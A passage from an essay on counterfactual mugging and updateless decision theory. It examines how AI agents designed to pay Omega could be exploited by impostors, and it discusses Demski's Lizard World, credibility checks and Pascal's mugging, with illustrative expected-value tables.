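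Nesov seems to have accepted this. Another LessWrong post reports his admission that he did not know what he would do in his own scenario in real life, because nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber Nomegas. A reply to the post says that you couldn't credibly expect to observe that Omega is trustworthy, and that its trustworthiness is simply a premise of the thought experiment. The post's author wanted a decision theory that works in real life. The two then discussed what Omega would have to prove to an updateless agent. Omega would have to show that rivals had been unlikely by the agent's prior all along, which the author called "a very tall order". Showing that no rival exists today would not be enough.

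In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone who was not ready to commit either way was told that you commit only to paying "in exactly the situation I described", not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. But a policy assigns actions to what the agent observes, and an impostor can say the same things as Omega. An agent that can't tell them apart has to choose one response for both.

Suppose that before anyone approaches you, you assign a 4% probability to meeting an honest Omega, 95% to meeting an impostor who always says "tails", and 1% to meeting Nomega. Four per cent is about twice the 1.98% needed for paying to break even when impostors are the only worry. Paying is worth 0.04 × $4,950 − 0.95 × $100 = $103, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. If Nomega's share rises to 2% and the impostors' falls to 94%, paying is worth $104 but refusing is worth $200.

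## What the objection means for AI agents built to pay

Someone who designs an AI agent has to decide in advance how it should respond to Omega, whereas a person can wait until they meet Omega. This is because any decision procedure the designer builds will respond in some way to a stranger who makes the same claims as Omega.

Two LessWrong comments from 2009 give designers opposite advice. Under the post *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter who worked on AI wrote that any agent that refuses "will self-modify to give $100 in situations like this", and saw little point in studying decision theories that are unstable in this way. In another discussion, a commenter imagined that Omega was a trickster who wanted your money and posed as its more honest younger brother, Epsilon. The commenter argued that designing a decision theory that can be counterfactually mugged would then be a bad idea.

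The first claim follows from dynamic inconsistency. An agent that updates gains by making itself pay, if it can foresee its own refusal and edit its own code. LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory calls such self-modification inherently risky, which is a reason to build an agent that doesn't need it. In a passage quoted in *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander considers a version in which God asks for a few dollars and would have paid $1 million. Most people keep their money, but Alexander thinks an AI's designer would probably want the AI to pay.

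The gain may be tiny, however. According to topynate, precommitting to pay is worth $4,950 times the probability that Omega appears. If that probability is one in a billion, precommitting is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. In the same thread, brianm considered putting $101 in escrow or hiring an assassin to punish him for refusing, and concluded that only a free method would be worth using.

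The formula also leaves out impostors. An agent that rewrites itself to pay everyone who makes the speech will also pay impostors, so you have to subtract $100 for each one it expects to meet. If it expects enough of them, it has no reason to rewrite itself. The two comments are compatible because the first is about agents that know Omega is honest and the second is about agents that may be dealing with a trickster.

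In his 2020 paper on decision-theoretic weaknesses in advanced AI, Stephen Casper assumed an honest Omega and so counted refusal to pay as the weakness. The credibility objection points to the opposite weakness of paying anyone who claims to be Omega.

### Paying everyone and paying on evidence

Nesov's thought experiment stipulates that Omega is honest. If a designer writes the same assumption into an agent's code, the agent will trust everyone who approaches it, whether or not they are honest. The agent therefore has to find out for itself whether it is dealing with an honest Omega.

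The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose everyone knows that a certain agent pays anyone who makes Omega's speech. Before the toss, each honest Omega that chooses this agent is worth $4,950 to it on average, and each impostor costs it $100. The agent loses money overall if it attracts more than 49.5 impostors for every honest Omega, which is equivalent to the 1.98% threshold. It could easily reach that ratio, because impostors benefit from seeking out a known payer. With 10 impostors per honest Omega, the agent gains an average of $3,950 for each honest Omega. If more impostors learn that it pays and the ratio rises to 100, it loses an average of $5,050 instead.

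Now suppose the agent has a check that every honest Omega passes and 99% of impostors fail. If it pays only those who pass, each impostor costs it $1 on average, so paying is worthwhile if there is at least one honest Omega for about every 4,950 impostors.

| Impostors per honest Omega | Pay everyone | Pay those who pass | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +$2,950 | +$4,930 | $0 |
| 1,000 | −$95,050 | +$3,950 | $0 |
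| 10,000 | −$995,050 | −$5,050 | $0 |

The limit of 4,950 holds only if the check is free and impostors don't get better at passing it. If each check costs $1, the limit falls by about half. If impostors learn to pass 10% of the time, it falls to 495.

All three columns show updateless policies. The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* takes the result of any check as part of its input, so an agent can pay after one result and refuse after another without revising its prior.

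This also helps answer the question from the Alignment Forum thread about why an agent may use evidence of Omega's honesty but not the result of the coin toss. When the agent decides how to respond to someone who has passed, it can ignore ordinary impostors who fail, because its response doesn't affect what they get. It can't ignore the heads branch, because Omega's prediction there depends on that response. The different treatment follows from what the agent's choice affects, so it doesn't have to be stipulated.

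### What could serve as a check

People have tried counterfactual mugging on each other, with mixed success. In *You have just been counterfactually mugged*, the poster promised to roll a die. On a 5 or 6, the poster would donate $20 to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, if they predicted that Yudkowsky would post a silly comment when asked. On any other number, they would ask him for the comment. The first roll was a 5. The poster reported making the donation and said this had at least proved their honesty, then rolled again, got a 1 and asked for the comment.

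Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the second roll suggested a plan to keep rolling until a losing number came up, and proposed using a trusted witness or replacing the die with the 100th decimal digit of pi. The mugger would pay $20 if the digit was 0 and otherwise ask for $1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed a good target, and his colleague Anders Sandberg seemed a good mugger. According to a later note, they ran the experiment, the digit was not 0, and Bostrom paid, as Sandberg had predicted.

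Bostrom could look up the digit of pi himself, but he had to trust that Sandberg would have paid him $20. If Sandberg predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth 0.1 × $20 × *q* − 0.9 × $1, where *q* is Bostrom's credence that Sandberg is honest. This is positive if *q* is above 45%. It is easy to be that confident in a colleague, but very hard with a stranger.

Bostrom's payment is weak evidence of what he would do in Nesov's problem, because he would see Sandberg again. Commenters raised a similar worry about Yudkowsky, who might look insincere about his decision theory if he refused to pay. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario is supposed to exclude such harm to reputation, and that anyone would pay if it didn't.

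One commenter suggested a better procedure. The mugger chooses a list of people in advance and approaches each of them once, provided the mugger honestly thinks they would pay. Afterwards, the statistics of the die rolls show whether the mugger was honest.

An AI agent could use records like these to check the mugger if the mugger could not alter them. With Nesov's coin, about half of the predicted payers should have received $10,000. An impostor could build a good record by paying people, but 15 payouts would cost $150,000, and the impostor would need 1,500 victims at $100 each to recover it.

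Decision puzzles often include a record of this sort. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, society may have watched Omega for a long time without ever seeing it predict wrongly. Abram Demski observes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people usually add such details to help a reluctant listener imagine the scene, and that on one view they are irrelevant to the decision. He considers them somewhat more important, because a realistic agent has to learn what problem it faces. For counterfactual mugging, the record would have to cover payouts as well as predictions.

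### Learning with a fixed prior

Good records may still not be enough to make an updateless agent pay. Demski sets out three assumptions behind the usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging: the agent has already learned a fair amount about the world, it has enough evidence to be confident that it faces the problem described, and nothing else in its prior would change its decision. Records can help with the second assumption, but Demski finds the third implausible.

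In his example, Lizard World, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up among lizards who value updating for its own sake and give large rewards to agents whose policy is to update. The agent ends up on Earth and meets an Omega. If the lizards offer more than Omega does, the agent refuses to pay, however good Omega's record is. Knowing that it is on Earth doesn't help, because the lizards, like Nomega, base their reward on what it would do there. No check can screen them out as it can ordinary impostors.

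The designer would probably struggle to leave the lizards out of the prior, because an agent that has to learn about the world from scratch needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, which gives non-negligible weight to many bizarre worlds. A prior broad enough for the agent to discover an honest Omega is therefore likely to contain something that interferes with acting on the discovery.

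Demski's other example is an agent that never stops paying. Omega collects $100, then returns every week forever to ask for another $100, explaining that it is still using the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. If paying once is right by the prior, paying every week is right too, because each week adds another $100 to the loss after tails and another $10,000 to the gain after heads. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week, many readers who paid happily at first would feel foolish. For those who wouldn't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, so the agent keeps paying for the sake of a world that is mathematically impossible.

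Demski doesn't question Omega's honesty here, but a con artist could tell the same story. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, an impostor who always says "tails" would be 1,024 times as likely as an honest Omega to ask for money ten weeks in a row. With a single coin, weekly requests after the first give the agent no new evidence, because an honest Omega whose coin had landed tails would also keep coming back. An agent whose credence in Omega's honesty is just high enough to pay once will therefore keep paying, at a cost of $5,200 a year.

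As a remedy, Demski considers but doesn't fully endorse having the agent eventually update on every observation while staying updateless about recent ones. Suppose the delay is a year. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can learn from old tosses that Omega pays on heads, and it will still pay this week because it hasn't updated on the latest toss. If Omega keeps using the same toss, the agent stops paying after a year. It also stops giving weight to the lizards once it has updated on being on Earth.

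Demski has an imagined critic argue against this. The critic says that UDT sacrifices money in one branch only when it has a good reason to, and that eventual learning tells the agent to ignore that reason. An agent that knew it would stop paying after a year would want to rewrite itself before the toss, since stopping would forfeit $10,000 a week in the heads branch. The designer could instead choose a prior that limits such connections between branches, but would then have to explain why reality limits them too. Without that explanation, the designer is advising the agent to be deluded.

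Demski grants for now that reality may contain lizards and endless requests, but he doubts that UDT agents would be any more stable. A property "tiles" if agents keep it when they modify themselves or build successors, and Demski says he knows of no theorem that UDT tiles. His *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and studies several versions of UDT. In his reply to the critic, he says he thinks an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. If he is right, the 2009 argument from self-modification counts against that agent as well as against one that refuses to pay.

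The critic answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski responds by supposing that we knew the correct human utility function and could build a UDT agent that used it, leaving only the prior to choose. The critic would give the AI our own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is, so the critic suggests that the AI estimate it by studying humans. Demski asks whether the AI should be updateless about its estimate. The critic says no, because if the AI had two candidates for the human prior, and an even mixture of them would lead to catastrophe, we would want it to find out which was right and drop the other.

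This seems a strong reply, because the critic now agrees that a designer would want the agent to update on some things. A designer would presumably want the agent to learn whether Omegas are honest but stay updateless about a recent coin toss. Demski thinks some condition separates the two kinds of case but doesn't claim to have found it.

### Larger promises

A stranger can also make the agent's evidence matter less by promising more money. For an agent that values every dollar equally, the 1% threshold after "tails" falls to one in 10,000 if Omega says it would have paid $1 million, and to one in 10 million for $1 billion. A fixed check therefore offers little protection. With a $1 billion prize, passing the check that 1% of impostors pass would justify paying even if there were nearly 500 million impostors per honest Omega.

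This leads to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Bostrom described. A mugger asks an agent how likely he is to honour a deal, and the agent says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for 20 now in return for 100 quadrillion tomorrow. The expected payout is 100, so an agent that maximises expected value will hand over the 20. The agent finds out the next day that the mugger lied, but a false claim that a coin landed tails isn't exposed in this way, because the person making it never has to break a promise.

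One answer is to give the agent a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can matter. If nothing can matter more than 1,000 times as much as $100, the threshold for a $100 request never falls below one in 1,000. But if a mugger asks for only $1, the threshold could still be as low as one in 100,000, and many small requests add up. The agent would also be indifferent between all prizes above the limit, including those offered by an honest Omega.

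Another answer is not to believe such people. A LessWrong commenter argued that anyone can attempt this kind of mugging and that common sense defeats it. The reply was that an AI would have to learn to dismiss the mugger without also dismissing asteroid collisions and other unlikely disasters. Also, no track record, however long, could raise a credence of zero.

A milder form of disbelief is more promising. A liar can offer $1 billion as easily as $10,000, but far fewer honest beings could pay it, so the agent should usually become more suspicious as the prize grows. If its credence falls at least tenfold whenever the prize rises tenfold, a mugger gains nothing by promising more. But a broad prior such as Solomonoff's may not lower credence this fast, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

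Demski also discusses an approach in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other, so that none can require unlimited sacrifices from the rest. In his toy example, the agent has $500 and Omega will approach it five times using the same coin. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth under heads and its final wealth under tails.

| Times it pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
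|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, and raising the prize, even to $1 billion each time, doesn't change this. Demski wonders whether similar reasoning could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World as "too greedy", though he admits the idea needs a lot more work. The rule limits how much Omega can get from the agent by promising a large prize, but the calculation assumes that Omega is honest, so an impostor who told the same story would still leave with $200.
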